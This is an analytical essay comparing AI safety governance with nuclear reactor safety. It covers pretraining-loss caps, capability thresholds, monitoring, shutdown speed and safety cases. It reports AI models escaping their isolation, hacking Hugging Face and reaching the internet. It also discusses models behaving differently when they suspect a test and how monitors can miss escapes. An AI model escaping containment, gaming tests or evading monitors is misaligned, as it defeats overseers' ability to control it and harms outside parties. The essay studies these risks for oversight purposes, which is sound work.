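A loss threshold of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's own models, with nearly equal losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. OpenAI's longer record supports this. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though it has since fallen a long way. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining.

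Kaplan's second objection is that a company can alter a model's perplexity by changing how it trains or tests the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give some real tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Any auditor would notice that, but subtler changes might be hard to tell from ordinary research decisions.

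The number can also mislead when nobody is cheating. The four-token sentence above had a total probability of 1/256. If another model gives the whole sentence the same probability but splits it into eight tokens, the typical probability per token is 1/2. Perplexity falls from 4 to 2 and its logarithm from 1.39 to 0.69, although both models predict the sentence equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look much closer to any fixed limit. This flaw is probably the easiest to fix. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could easily make a shared set of test texts, and dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove most of the distortion.

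The third objection is that if companies cannot improve pretraining, they may put smaller pretrained models through much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, accept much of this but also worry that researchers can keep discovering better methods while a cap holds, without using them. If somebody then steals those methods, or a company breaks the agreement, AI abilities could jump in a short time. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because an incomplete limit would gain some time and companies could amend it later.

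No safety analysis shows that a model with a perplexity of 0.70 is safe and one at 0.68 is not, so a perplexity limit would lack the kind of analysis that supports a reactor's operating limit. Chernobyl's operators did not know what their minimum of 15 control rods protected them from, but with a perplexity limit, even the people who set it would not know what it protected against.

### The limits companies already have

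AI companies have written limits tied to particular dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines thresholds for what a model can do, for example in attacking computer systems. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found similar commitments across the industry, including promises to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

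These limits have affected what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It also said that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

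The wording leaves a lot to judgment, since "sufficiently" is not defined numerically. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations. A reactor operator can see on a gauge that pressure has passed a limit, but whether testers find that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

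According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measurements: a score for a model's abilities after all training, direct tests of whether it can evade the monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is closest to a hazard analysis because it tests whether a particular safeguard works against a particular model. The other two track how fast the danger might be growing.

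### Instruments and a model that suspects a test

Tests of AI systems can mislead because testers observe how a model behaves in the test and must infer how it will behave in real use. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way, since it showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

Good behavior in tests is less informative if a model can distinguish tests from other situations and might behave differently when tested. Davidmanheim quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and training. That awareness may not change how a model behaves.

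A clean test result can be much weaker evidence if the model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose, using invented and deliberately pessimistic numbers, that a dangerous model would misbehave in 10 percent of scenarios when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did. If it never suspected a test, its chance of getting through 100 scenarios without misbehaving would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result would be excellent evidence that the model was not of this kind. If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, it would misbehave in only 0.4 percent of scenarios, and its chance of a clean result would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67 percent.

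Testers could run 2,500 scenarios instead, so that about 100 would go unsuspected. That works only if suspicion varies randomly across scenarios. If the most dangerous situations also look the most artificial, extra scenarios add little.

Researchers can also look inside a model, which in principle should reveal aims that its behavior does not. But according to Pachocki, a model's intelligence comes mostly from a training process that is simpler but harder to interpret than the methods developers build around it. In proposing his cap, he also assumes that people still need to get better at understanding and monitoring AI.

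A third instrument is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI tests how easily each model can be monitored through this reasoning, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and he suggests a successor to this kind of monitoring as one milestone for lifting a limit. Chernobyl's operators had to wait 10 to 15 minutes for a reading of their margin, but they had no reason to expect that improving the reactor would make the computer less accurate.

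### A halt within 35 seconds

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target the company. OpenAI strengthened its defenses, but they were not enough, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. On September 20, an agent in a training environment gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

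After an OpenAI agent got online, a monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) attributes the delay to a failure of the automatic shutdown. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the failure and added two independent layers of blocking.

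OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it does not depend on individual researchers remembering to put a stop function in their programs. There is a delay because those computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models that OpenAI counts as frontier models stop too. This is good engineering because a fault in the shutdown system does not leave those models running unsupervised.

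Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on the failure. Fermi's rods needed two seconds, and his pile's power took a minute or more to double. Chernobyl's rods needed 18 seconds, and the power was surging after three. For AI, one relevant speed is how much a system can do before it stops. OpenAI has used as many as 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, an invented rate, the group would do the following:

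| Time | Actions by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 35,000 |
| 15 minutes | 900,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 9 million |

Most of those actions would be harmless steps in a calculation. But the table shows that the halt itself is now a small part of the delay. With the September times, detection would take 15 minutes, review 3 minutes, and the halt 35 seconds, or about 3 percent of the total. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would therefore help much less than detecting the problem sooner. OpenAI has removed the review stage for one kind of failure, and its system now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

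How quickly a system must be halted also depends on the kind of harm. An agent could send out a confidential file in about a second, so only a safeguard that blocks the transfer beforehand would help. An attack on another company's network might take hours, so a halt within 35 seconds would be fast enough, provided that an alarm sounds. If a model introduced small errors into safety research over several months, the speed of the halt would hardly matter, because the errors would be hard to detect.

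### OpenAI's argument for containing a model in training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

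*Managing frontier AI risk* is not a full safety case, but its account of the research stage can be set out as one. The argument starts from the admission that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so safety at this stage has to come mainly from containment and monitoring.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training cannot reach the internet | Restricted permissions, virtual machines and a closed network surround it, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out | Earlier barriers failed in July and September, and the next model may be better at this than the ones doing the testing |
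| If it does get out, monitors will notice | OpenAI monitors all output from frontier models in research, and the September alarm came within 15 minutes | An escape that no monitor noticed would not appear in the record |
| A halt will then limit the damage | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Some harm takes less time than that, and detection comes first |

Each claim in the table is a backup in case the one before it fails. The first has the best evidence for today's models because OpenAI attacks its own barriers with the strongest tools it has. Even so, it will take time to show that the new barriers are better. Forkast counts two escapes in three months. If escapes continued at that rate, there would still be a 26 percent chance of seeing none in the next two months. It would take about four and a half months without an escape to reject the old rate with 95 percent confidence,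 and by then OpenAI would probably be training a different model.

The second claim is the weakest. The third depends on it completely, and its record is mixed. The September alarm was quick, but OpenAI began treating the July matter as a security incident only on July 5, a day after an internal service that the models were exploiting had broken down. OpenAI has greatly extended its monitoring since then, but the evidence is still mainly what the monitors caught, which is a poor guide to how much they miss. A better test would be to plant a known set of harmless examples of misbehavior and count how many the monitors find.

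The layers may also fail together. OpenAI relies on defense in depth, so that if one layer fails, another prevents or limits the harm. In the domestic boiler, one faulty probe disabled both the thermostat and the cut-out. For AI, the shared cause could be the model itself, because an ability that helps it get past one layer may also help it get past the next. An analyst therefore cannot estimate the chance of every layer failing by multiplying their separate failure rates, and nobody has reliable figures for those rates.

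The argument covers only research. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model is no longer in a sealed environment, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, which it had considered too unreliable to depend on at the earlier stage. Before that step, OpenAI requires additional tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Afterward, it monitors all internal use of frontier models. These precautions are sensible, but they make safety depend more on tests and monitoring at a stage where mistakes would do more harm.

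### Who checks the evidence

Aviation and nuclear regulators can refuse permission to an operator whose evidence doesn't persuade them. OpenAI largely does its own review of a model before each new stage. Outside groups test its most capable models before public release, but both 2026 escapes happened earlier, during research. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the July incident after it was over.

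METR also had unusually good access when it studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and the limits of such a review. Anthropic could remove confidential information, and METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

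Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and the redactions may even favor safety if they keep competitors from accelerating. But outside readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see. METR's reviewers did see that evidence and said where the published version was incomplete, whereas in the case of the 737 MAX, the FAA's own officials never received a full account of MCAS.

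Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This would help most at the research stage, where the public sees least. The evaluators would still work by agreement with the company, so the arrangement would only really be tested if they objected to a training run that the company wanted to continue.

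### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Safety is harder to analyze for an advanced AI system than for a reactor. Engineers can write down how reactivity depends on steam, fuel temperature and the position of the rods, but nobody has an equation for loss of control, and developers may not be measuring the relevant quantities. An AI system may also behave better when it is being inspected, which an RBMK did not. And a reactor stays much the same for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model several times in a year, so evidence about one model is soon out of date.

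Other differences between reactors and AI systems make safety analysis easier. After an emergency shutdown, a reactor's fuel still produces enough heat to melt the core. A halted model does nothing further, although halting it does not recall what it has sent or repair what it has damaged. Developers can also copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and record every calculation inside it, even if they cannot yet explain most of them. Soviet engineers could not repeat the night of April 25 at Unit 4, and had to rely on computer simulations that gave conflicting results. Testing an emergency halt on an AI system also costs very little, so a company could do it every day.

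AI developers also have many small failures to learn from, and on this point Yudkowsky's comparison is unfair to them. The Leningrad accident of 1975 exposed weaknesses in the RBMK that Soviet engineers did not repair until after Chernobyl, more than ten years later. OpenAI rebuilt its barriers within weeks of the July escape and again within days of the September one. OpenAI also lets any employee propose that an incident be made public, whereas Soviet officials hid accidents from the people who ran the plants.

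Developers can repair a failure quickly without understanding its cause, and the first set of repairs did not prevent the second escape. Small failures also help predict only those failures that look like them from the start. Clumsy misbehavior gives developers something to fix, but a model that became good at recognizing tests could produce fewer incidents while becoming more dangerous. A fall in reported incidents would then be hard to interpret unless developers also measured how many incidents their monitors miss.
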